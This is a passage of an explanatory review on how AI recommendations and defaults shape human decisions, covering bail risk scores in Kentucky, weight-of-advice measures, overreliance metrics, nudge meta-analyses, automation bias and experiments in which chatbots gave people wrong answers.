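# How AI recommendations shape human decisions, and when bad ones lead to harm

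## Suggestions, recommendations and defaults, and how their influence is measured

An AI recommendation is an output of a computer system that names an action for a person to take, such as releasing a defendant, ordering a scan or waiting a day before calling a doctor. Courts and hospitals use these recommendations, as do the many people who ask chatbots about everyday decisions. In most of these settings a person still makes the final choice, partly for legal reasons. As Berger, Analytis and colleagues point out in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a human expert can be accountable for a decision in a way that an algorithm cannot, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses.

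How often people follow recommendations determines whether that final say protects anyone from a bad one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and why. Some treat a recommendation as a kind of default, which people accept because accepting takes no effort. Others point to experiments in which people discount advice, and distrust machines in particular. Still others argue that a recommendation works by changing who takes the blame when things go wrong. Testing these views against one another requires care about exactly what the person saw and what counts as influence.

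### One risk score, five forms

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges in Kentucky set bail between 2011 and 2013. Within a day of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer had a risk score, based on a checklist mostly about criminal history, that predicted whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the score.

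Take a defendant with nine points. The same score could reach the judge in five forms.

| Form | What the judge gets | If the judge does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | "Moderate risk" | No decision |
| Flag | A mark on the file: below the high-risk line | No decision |
| Recommendation | "Release without money bail" | No decision |
| Preselected option | An order with "release without money bail" already ticked | The tick stays, and the judge's signature puts it into effect |
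| Action taken unless stopped | Notice that release goes ahead at six o'clock unless the judge objects | The defendant goes free |

Until June 2011, officers in Kentucky could tell judges a defendant's risk level, but it came with no recommendation. A new state law then made release without money bail the recommendation for every defendant at low or moderate risk, though the score was still calculated the same way. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

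To turn a prediction into a recommendation, someone has to choose a cut-off. In Kentucky, about 90% of cases scored below the high-risk cut-off of 14 and so qualified for the lenient recommendation, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that the state would have had to set the cut-off at 4 to match what judges already did, and that a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them toward harsher decisions than before. Since the same scores are compatible with any of these cut-offs, a recommendation can be bad even when the prediction behind it is accurate.

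The forms at the bottom of the table are hypothetical for this judge, but similar ones exist. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, a randomized trial of 562 patients with advanced cancer selected by an algorithm, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) made a palliative care consultation the default order and required a justification for opting out. With the default, 44% of patients had the consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. Kentucky has since gone further than any form in the table for some cases. According to Darcy (2026), in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, court staff now release some low- and moderate-risk defendants charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors without calling a judge. For the rest, a judge sees the risk scores together with a recommendation.

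Predictions, flags and recommendations are forms of advice. A judge who ignores advice, whether because she disagrees with it or because she has forty more cases to hear, makes the decision she would have made anyway. Preselected options and actions that go ahead unless someone stops them are defaults, which take effect or stay selected if the person does nothing. So bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, while a bad default can do harm just because someone was not paying attention.

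Recommendations and defaults overlap a little in practice. Kentucky's recommendation never took effect automatically, since the judge had to announce a decision on the phone. But the judge had to give a short explanation only when departing from it, so following it took slightly less effort, as accepting a default can.

### The judge-advisor study

Psychologists developed ways to measure the influence of advice well before AI advice was common. In their standard method, the judge-advisor study, the person making the decision (the "judge") gives an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate.

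Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical experiment with 30 students. Each student used a computer to give dates for fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw the same questions again, this time with their own first answer beside that of an "advisor", which the computer had drawn at random from fifty real answers to that question in an earlier study. In the sample item, the student's answer was 1905 and the advisor's was 1830. The student then typed a final answer. The students did not learn the correct dates during the experiment. Each final answer with a smaller error than average earned a small bonus, so they had a reason to make good use of the advice.

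The result is a number called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, 0.5 means they averaged it with the advice, and 1 means they adopted the advice. If someone first says 100, is advised 200 and settles on 137, the weight is (137 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.37. Yaniv's students averaged 0.27, which would mean a final answer of about 1885 on the Suez question.

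The weight cannot be computed when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula's denominator is zero. When the final answer lies outside the range between the first estimate and the advice, the result is no longer a proportion, though this happened less than 5% of the time in Yaniv's data.

### The same average can hide very different risks

An average weight of 0.37 could come from people who behave quite differently. Suppose the numbers above are doses of a drug in milligrams. The right dose is 100, a faulty system suggests 200, and anything above 150 does serious harm. A hundred clinicians each write down 100, then see the suggestion.

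| What the 100 clinicians do | Final doses | Average weight | Harmful doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move 37% of the way | 100 at 137 mg | 0.37 | 0 |
| 37 adopt the advice, 63 ignore it | 37 at 200 mg, 63 at 100 mg | 0.37 | 37 |
| 10 adopt it, 50 move 54% of the way, 40 ignore it | 10 at 200 mg, 50 at 154 mg, 40 at 100 mg | 0.37 | 60 |

If harm began at 120 milligrams instead, universal compromise would be the worst of the three patterns, because all 100 doses would be harmful. The average alone does not distinguish these situations.

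Real data look most like the bottom row because they mix all three responses. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalyzed several judge-advisor studies and found weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. They model the decision in two steps: a person first declines, adopts or compromises, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. The average weight is then the share who adopt, plus the share who compromise multiplied by how far they move on average (in the bottom row, 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.54). A low average may therefore be due largely to people who declined the advice.

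Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied widely between studies, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised. A published average of 0.3 therefore can't be read as a 30% chance that a given person will accept a dangerous suggestion.

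Many decisions are also binary, such as whether a judge sets money bail. Suppose a judge sets it whenever she puts the chance of misconduct above 25%, and an algorithm puts the chance at 10%. If her own estimate was 30% and she gives the algorithm's a weight of 0.37, her estimate falls to about 23% and she no longer sets bail. If she started at 45%, the same weight brings her to about 32% and she still sets bail. The algorithm moved her estimate further in the second case, but an observer who saw only her decision would conclude that it had no effect.

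### What a following rate leaves out

For choices like these, researchers use the "following rate" instead of a distance measure. It is the share of cases in which the person's final choice is the recommended one. Much of its appeal is that anyone with a log of recommendations and decisions can calculate it. However, it doesn't distinguish people who were swayed by the recommendation from those who would have made the same choice anyway.

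Measuring the influence of a bad recommendation requires both the following rate, which is how often people follow it, and the unaided error rate, which is how often they would have made the same bad choice without it. Suppose a system wrongly recommends sending a patient home, and 40 of 100 doctors do so. The following rate is 40%. If 35 of 100 similar doctors would have sent the patient home without the system, the recommendation accounts for 5 of the 40 bad discharges. If only 5 would have, it accounts for 35. If 50 would have, the doctors did better with the bad recommendation than without it, perhaps because something about it made them consider the case more carefully.

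It helps to ask what happened to the doctors who would otherwise have got it right. With an unaided error rate of 5%, the recommendation turned 35 out of 95 of them, or 37%. With an unaided error rate of 35%, it turned 5 out of 65, about 8%. (Both figures assume that the bad recommendation put nobody right.)

To find the unaided error rate, researchers can ask each person for a decision before showing the recommendation, or give the same cases to a separate group that never sees one. Of the 22 experiments on AI advice reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 asked for a first decision. This makes it easy to see when people change their minds. But people may be less willing to change an answer they have already committed to, and in a clinic they may see the recommendation from the start, before they have formed an answer. Using a separate group avoids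 that problem, but it shows only the net difference between the groups, not which individuals changed their decisions because of the advice.

Overreliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Researchers count overreliance in different ways, so published figures should be read with some caution. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts every case in which a participant follows wrong advice, and calls this "detrimental adherence". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who began with the right answer and then abandoned it. If an AI wrongly recommends sending a patient home, and 40 doctors do so but 35 of them would have done so anyway, the first method gives 40 cases of overreliance and the second gives 5.

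Discrimination is the gap between how often people follow right recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. It is separate from how readily they follow recommendations in general. Someone who follows 90% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones has a discrimination of ten percentage points, as does someone who follows 40% and 30%, but the first person will act on far more bad advice.

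The same overlap that distorts following rates can also distort this measure. A person who never reads the recommendations might get 70% of yes-or-no cases right on her own. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, her choices will match 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. She would appear to have a discrimination of 40 points, even though the recommendations had no influence on her.

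Berger and colleagues deal with this by looking at cases in which the person's first judgment and the AI's disagreed. Across ten datasets, people in that position switched to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, a gap of 14 points. The team also borrows a pair of measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell a signal from noise. Write H for the rate of following right advice and F for the rate of following wrong advice, and let z turn each rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

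d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well people tell good advice from bad, with 0 meaning no ability. c measures general reluctance, with positive values for people who tend to reject advice whatever its quality. Accepting 34% of good advice and 20% of bad advice gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people were weak at telling the two apart and rather unwilling to take either.

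### Why some movement toward advice is rational

This unwillingness tends to make judgments less accurate, because moving toward advice usually helps even when the adviser knows no more than the person asking. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives a simple example. The true value is 100 and two people guess 110 and 120. Their average, 115, is off by 15, which is also the expected error from picking one of the two guesses at random. If the second person guesses 80 instead, the individual errors are still 10 and 20, but they fall on opposite sides of the truth, so the average, 95, is off by only 5. Averaging does as well as a random pick when both guesses err in the same direction, and better when they don't.

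The Suez question is a good example of this. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's guess of 1905 was 36 years too late and the advisor's guess of 1830 was 39 years too early. Their midpoint, 1867 or 1868, is within two years of the correct date. A student who gave the advice a weight of only 0.27 would have answered 1885, still 16 years too late.

If a person and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent and unbiased, the average of their estimates has half the error variance of either one. More generally, the best weight on the adviser's estimate is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. This gives 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.75 when the person's variance is three times the adviser's. A weight of 0.37 on an equally accurate adviser is therefore too low.

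Averaging an estimate with advice can improve accuracy even when both usually err in the same direction. When Herzog and Hertwig paired students' estimates of historical dates with those of random fellow students, the two fell on opposite sides of the truth in under 18% of cases, but averaging still improved accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. Averaging stops helping when the advice is too far off. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, averaging helps as long as the advice lies between 70 and 110. Advice of 60 gives an average of 85, which is further from the truth than the first estimate. Shared errors also reduce the benefit. A doctor and a system that both learned from the same flawed records will tend to err in the same direction.

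The case for averaging rests on its results over many pieces of advice of ordinary quality. Someone who sensibly makes it a habit will also move toward the occasional terrible suggestion. If the correct dose is 100 milligrams and a faulty suggestion is 200, averaging the two gives the patient 150, which is at the edge of serious harm.

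## The view that a recommendation works as a default

One view is that people usually accept AI recommendations, for much the same reasons they leave the settings on a new phone alone. Someone has already picked an option, presumably for a reason, and picking a different one takes work. If this is right, leaving the final decision to a person offers little protection against bad recommendations, because the person will usually accept them.

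Much of the view's appeal comes from research on ordinary defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes two well-known examples. Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. When donation was the default, 82% agreed, but only 42% did when the default was not to donate. Madrian and Shea found that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrollment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

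In the organ donation experiment, 79% of participants who had to choose without a default agreed to donate, which can serve as the unaided rate. The non-donation default raised refusals from 21% to 58%, so it changed the decisions of 37 of every 79 people who would otherwise have agreed, or 47%. The donation default had almost no effect. Although 82% of participants given that default followed it, it changed the decisions of only 3 of every 21 people who would otherwise have refused, or 14%.

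### Why people keep defaults

Psychologists usually offer three explanations for these results: people take the default as advice, keeping it saves effort, and they come to see it as something they already have. Not all of these explanations apply to an AI recommendation.

The idea that a default is a kind of advice comes from McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, they found that default effects occur partly because the choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude. An employee enrolled in a pension plan by default may conclude that her employer thinks she should save. This explanation extends easily to AI recommendations, which make the implied advice explicit.

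But an endorsement only helps if people respect its source. White and colleagues list a study in which consumers decided whether to accept the default settings for products such as computers and vacation packages, and skeptical consumers moved away from the defaults. If AI recommendations work through endorsement, people who distrust a system should follow it less, and some may do the opposite of what it recommends.

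Someone who keeps a default avoids both the steps needed to change it, such as a click or a phone call, and the thought needed to decide whether to change it. When hospital software has already filled in an order, the doctor can skip both. A chatbot's answer saves only the thinking, because the person still has to ask for it and then act on it. The research on defaults therefore has a lot of bearing on AI advice if people keep defaults to avoid thinking, but little if they keep them mainly to avoid the extra steps.

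There is little evidence that effort matters. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found no sign that defaults had a stronger effect when keeping them was easier than switching. Defaults did have a stronger effect when people saw them as endorsements or as the status quo.

People favor the status quo because giving something up feels worse than never having had it. A doctor who unticks a preselected referral may feel that she is taking something away from the patient. Advice doesn't usually have this advantage, because someone who has already formed an opinion is more likely to treat that opinion as her starting point. Her reluctance to give things up would then work against the AI. A suggestion that arrives before she has thought about the case might become her starting point instead.

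Taken together, these explanations suggest that AI advice should benefit from endorsement and from saving people thought, but not from inertia.

### How large is the default effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled studies with 73,675 participants in total. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). As a rough guide, if half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 75%.

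That average covers very different results. Defaults worked in most of the studies, had no significant effect in several and backfired in two. According to White and colleagues, effects ranged from about −0.5 to 2, and the features that Jachimowicz and colleagues examined, such as the subject of the decision, explained only 6.7% of the variation. In one study of human papillomavirus vaccination, 75% of parents accepted the vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in, but only 52% did when vaccination was the default.

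The published average may also be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than disappointing ones. In 2022, researchers disputed how much this bias affected the evidence on "nudges", a broader group of techniques that steer people's choices without removing any options. Mertens and colleagues had pooled more than 200 studies, with over 440 effect sizes by the count in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, and reported an average effect of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data with a method that combines several models of how selective publication could distort results. The average fell to 0.04, which would move an even split to about 52%, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work.

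This conclusion is too strong for defaults. Mertens and colleagues grouped defaults with other changes to the structure of a choice. For that group, the correction by Maier and colleagues reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the corrected data fit an effect and no effect about equally well. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the data favored an effect by about three to one. For nudges that only provide information, the corrected average was zero, and the data favored no effect by 34 to one.

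A single average probably doesn't mean much here either. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, looked at the individual studies behind the original figure and asked whether it made sense to average them. In one case, the meta-analysis included a significant result for White students but left out the non-significant result for the whole sample. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects to the corrected averages, because hundreds of different interventions can't all have the same effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* that nudges may work under certain conditions, but that researchers have barely begun to identify those conditions.

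An average effect near zero for nudges doesn't rule out large effects from particular defaults. In the randomized trial by Parikh and colleagues, a default order made palliative care consultations more than five times as common.

White and colleagues propose that time is one of the missing conditions. In their first experiment, 122 online workers earned an extra ten cents. Some learned that the money would go to a children's cancer charity unless they clicked on a smiley face, and the others learned that it would go there only if they clicked. The researchers recorded how long each person took to decide. In later experiments they controlled the time, sometimes allowing only two seconds. Across the four experiments and several pilots, defaults had a clear advantage when decisions were quick and little or none when people had longer. This was true even when participants didn't know that their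 time was limited.

With two seconds to decide, some people may end up with the default because they ran out of time to choose anything else. That is a serious concern for a preselected option, but less of one for advice, because a recommended option isn't selected automatically when time runs out.

Time is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. New employees have much longer than two seconds to think about a retirement plan, yet the default still had a large effect on them. Two earlier experiments found that time made no difference, although White and colleagues point out that even the quick decisions in those experiments took about 20 seconds or more. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, reports that people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

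### Automation bias

Psychologists who studied aviation developed a similar worry. As cockpits became more automated, pilots spent more of their time monitoring systems that were nearly always right, and researchers suspected that pilots would stop checking the other instruments. Mosier and Skitka named this problem automation bias in 1996.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a pilot misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, she follows a wrong instruction even though other instruments contradict it. Omission errors are much like the effect of a default, since the pilot does nothing when nothing prompts her to act. Commission errors are closer to the effect of a bad recommendation, because the pilot has to act to follow it.

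The common cause is that the person could have checked the recommendation and didn't, which fits the idea that people accept recommendations to save themselves thought. Unlike a cockpit system, a chatbot will answer questions on almost any subject and usually gives a fluent explanation, and the person using it may have no instruments to check it against. Two recent sets of experiments tested what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

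### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 had access to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Using the chatbot was optional, and participants typed in their own final answers.

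Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They argue that psychologists should treat AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation.

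The figure of 79.8% makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. It leaves out the problems on which people didn't consult the chatbot, and some of those who gave the wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. A better measure of the damage is the difference in scores between the groups:

| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, gives the right answer | 71.0% |
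| Chatbot available, gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Having a wrong answer available lowered participants' accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which means that a net 31% of the answers that would otherwise have been right became wrong. This is still a large effect, but it is well below four in five.

Relying on the chatbot was not obviously foolish. Although it was wrong about half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51% correct, five points more than those without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be reasonable. But participants had little sense of when to stop deferring. Those with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers they received went up.

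The second experiment, with 485 participants, tested whether time pressure would make people more compliant. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one problem, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. If people follow AI to save time, the countdown should have made them follow it more. With the countdown, people followed wrong answers about as often as without it (72.3% of the time versus 74.6%) and followed right answers less often (67.4% versus 80.3%).

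The results differ somewhat when all three experiments are pooled. Shaw and Nave looked at the cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Overall, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one about 20% of the time, but under time pressure this fell to 6%. More of them rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong. So a person in a hurry may suspect that the chatbot is wrong but not have time to work out the right answer.

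In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people received 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because participants received both or neither.

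The improvement is less impressive alongside the scores on the one problem that each participant solved without the chatbot:

| Third experiment | Without the chatbot | With a wrong answer available | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

Pay and feedback made people better at the problems with or without a chatbot. Wrong answers from the chatbot still made them miss about the same share of the problems they would otherwise have got right. These shares are approximate because each participant answered only one problem alone, but they suggest that people can override a chatbot twice as often without much reduction in the harm from bad advice.

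### When people could say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted answers only as right or wrong. In many real decisions, people can also admit they don't know and wait, ask someone else or look for more evidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects whether people take that option in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

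The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers picked details people rarely write about, so that a language model would be likely to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could put each question to the model declined only 6% of the time. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using answers saved from the first run. This time, participants declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

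The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared next to every question, so participants no longer had to ask for it.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know": without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
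|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI on request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2: AI on request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: AI on request, reminders of the stakes | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3: AI on request, reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4: AI shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4: AI shown automatically | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across these three experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%. Someone who copied every saved answer would have scored close to that, averaging about 6%, because one of the three answers saved for the turtle question was "green", which the researchers accepted as correct. The average would have been about 11% if they also accepted an answer that described a red and white uniform as white with blue trim.

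In the last experiment, with no money at stake, people answered 38% of the questions wrong without AI and 92% wrong with it, an increase of about 53 points. About 33 of those points came from questions people would otherwise have answered "I don't know", and the other 20 came from questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. The AI's answers made a net 73% of the otherwise right answers wrong, compared with 31% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

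Part of that difference is due to exposure, since everyone in the last film experiment saw the AI's answer, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot only about half the time. The type of question probably matters too, because a careful person can check the price of the ball with a little algebra but can't work out the color of a turtle she doesn't remember.

Putting money at stake helped somewhat. People asked for the AI's answer less often, and they got more questions right when AI was available. But in the last experiment, participants who saw the AI's answers still lost an average of about six cents per question, while those without AI lost less than one cent. Anyone could have avoided losing money by saying "I don't know" six times.

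The researchers expected the presence of AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. They compare their results on following the AI with a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy. Accountability can also make people more likely to follow a recommendation, if doing so lowers their liability.

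### Objections to the experiments

Both teams arranged for the AI to be wrong far more often than people had reason to expect. Participants may have assumed that a tool built into a survey would work, and in everyday use it often would. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. These experiments therefore can't show how often AI leads people into mistakes, because that depends on how often it gives bad advice. They are more informative about how people respond to bad advice. People might respond differently, though, to a system they know from experience to be unreliable. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who could see their results as they went along rejected more wrong answers.

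The stakes were also very low. People have little reason to think hard about ten cents, but a doctor who could seriously harm a patient might check more carefully. Money did reduce reliance on the AI in the film experiments, so larger stakes might reduce it further, but neither team tested anything more than small sums.

Another objection is that people who choose to consult an AI are probably more willing to follow it. This is a good reason not to apply Shaw and Nave's figure of 79.8% to everyone, because participants who scored higher on trust in AI used the chatbot more and were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. But the objection does not explain the difference in scores between people with and without the chatbot, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to those groups at random and included everyone in the comparison. It also doesn't apply to the last film experiment, where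 people saw the AI's answer whether they wanted it or not.

The phrase "cognitive surrender" implies that people gave up thinking, which is harder to establish. Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the final answer. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, so someone could work through a problem, make the usual mistake, find that the chatbot agreed and be counted as having surrendered. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people checked the AI's answers elsewhere. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) provides some more direct evidence from software engineering students' own accounts. Some students said they no longer evaluated what the AI produced, and when they got stuck they turned to AI again instead of repairing their own understanding. Interviews like these show that this happens, but they don't measure how often.

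Finally, neither set of experiments made the AI's recommendation the default. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot and type in an answer. In the film experiments, a blank response counted as "I don't know", so anyone who did nothing had declined to answer. AI advice led people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, but if inertia were the main force, they should have left more questions blank.

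The results fit better with the idea that people take an AI's answer as an endorsement and are glad not to have to think the question through themselves. Trust was one of the clearest predictors of who followed wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.

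## The view that people discount advice and distrust machines

People who already have an answer tend to stay close to it, whoever is advising them, and many say they would rather not take advice from a machine. On this view, people's own opinions and their distrust of machines both make them less likely to follow a bad AI recommendation, so leaving the final decision to a person would offer real protection.

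Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed a chatbot's advice at high rates, but this doesn't refute the view that people discount advice. They had asked for help with problems that most people get wrong, and they may not have had a firm answer of their own. The evidence for discounting comes mainly from people who had committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

### Egocentric discounting

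People give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's, even when they have no reason to think they know more. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, named this habit egocentric discounting.

The finding that people discount advice has held up well. A meta-analysis of judge-advisor studies with 17,296 participants combined 346 measurements of the weight of advice and found an average of 0.39, whereas people who simply averaged the advice with their own estimate would score 0.5. Some studies with low weights are probably missing from the published record, so the true figure may be lower.

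The way studies described the adviser to participants made the most difference. Some presented the adviser as an expert, others as a fellow participant, and others as a novice.

| Quality of the adviser, as described | How far people moved | This weight is best if the adviser's typical error is |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 1.5 times their own |
| Neutral | 37% | 1.3 times their own |
| High | 48% | About the same as their own |

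The last column again assumes that both sets of errors are independent and unbiased. These figures suggest that people treat an expert as an equal. If the expert's typical error were half the size of their own, the best weight on the expert's advice would be 0.8, and people who moved only 48% of the way toward it would lose much of its benefit. Moving only part of the way would also limit the damage if the expert were badly wrong.

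Many kinds of people seem to discount advice. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture did not predict the average weight people gave to advice, although few of the studies included children or people over 65.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the discounting of advice. One is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. A student who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember why she thinks so, but she sees only the adviser's answer of 1830, without the reasoning behind it. This would explain why people take more advice when a question is hard or when they think they know little about the subject.

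Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people also fear bad advice more than they value good advice. This would make an adviser's reputation fall faster than it rises, and leave people with little trust in a stranger. The meta-analysis fits this idea. People moved 37% of the way toward the advice of someone they knew nothing about and 32% toward that of a poor adviser, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pride may also lead people to discount advice, since taking it can feel like giving up some independence or admitting to a mistake.

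In most judge-advisor studies, the advice is only a number from a stranger, whereas a chatbot gives reasons and answers follow-up questions. If people discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it, they will probably discount a chatbot's advice less.

To discount advice, people also need an opinion of their own. People in the film experiments who couldn't remember the color of the turtle had no first estimate, which may be one reason the AI's answers influenced them so much. Similarly, in the meta-analysis, people who knew nothing about the adviser moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are of the second kind.

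People rarely adopted advice outright in the studies that Helmer and colleagues pooled, which also supports the idea that people hold on to their own judgment. But responses varied widely between people, so a group that discounts advice on average can still include some people who accept whatever they are told.

A bigger problem is that nearly all of this evidence concerns numerical judgments. The meta-analysis did not cover choices between different kinds of option, such as whether to scan or discharge a patient. A doctor can't partly discharge a patient, so giving even modest weight to bad advice can change her decision if she was already close to changing her mind.

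### Advice that people know is useless

*On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants shifted their estimates toward advice even when they knew it was useless. The shift remained after the researchers accounted for how much participants meant to use the advice. This suggests that people move toward advice partly for reasons other than what they learn from it.

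Schultze and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number whether or not it is relevant. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The estimates differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the wheel's numbers. That is close to the weight people give an ordinary adviser, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the people watching the wheel had not given an answer first.

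Someone who is learning from an adviser should adjust their estimate less as the adviser gets worse, and not at all toward a random number. Schultze and colleagues found, however, that the shift due to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice. As a result, people tend to give good advice too little weight and very bad advice too much.

Suppose an estate agent values a house at $300,000, and software she knows is broken gives a figure of $500,000. She should give that figure zero weight. If anchoring gave it a weight of 0.1, her valuation would rise to $320,000, even though she believed she had ignored the software. A warning that a system is unreliable may therefore reduce how much people deliberately rely on it without removing the anchoring effect of its number.

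In the meta-analysis, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice of low-quality advisers, but this is weaker evidence of anchoring. Those advisers were poor rather than useless, so some movement toward their advice was sensible. The figure may also be slightly too high, because researchers usually record a weight of zero when someone moves away from the advice. Suppose ten people disregard the advice but guess again, and five happen to move a fifth of the way toward it while the other five move equally far away. Their average movement is zero, but the recorded average is 10%. This probably accounts for only a small part of the 32%, because most revised estimates fall between the first answer and the advice.

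The effect of anchoring is less clear when a recommendation contains no number. A suggested dose or bail amount can act as an ordinary anchor. A recommendation to release a defendant may have a similar effect by bringing reasons for release to mind, but the experiments on useless advice don't test that.

### Losing faith in an algorithm after it errs

None of this is specific to machines. The idea that people are especially wary of algorithms comes in large part from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Its five studies used two forecasting tasks. In one, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. In the other, they predicted how American states would rank by number of airline passengers. A statistical model also made predictions in both tasks.

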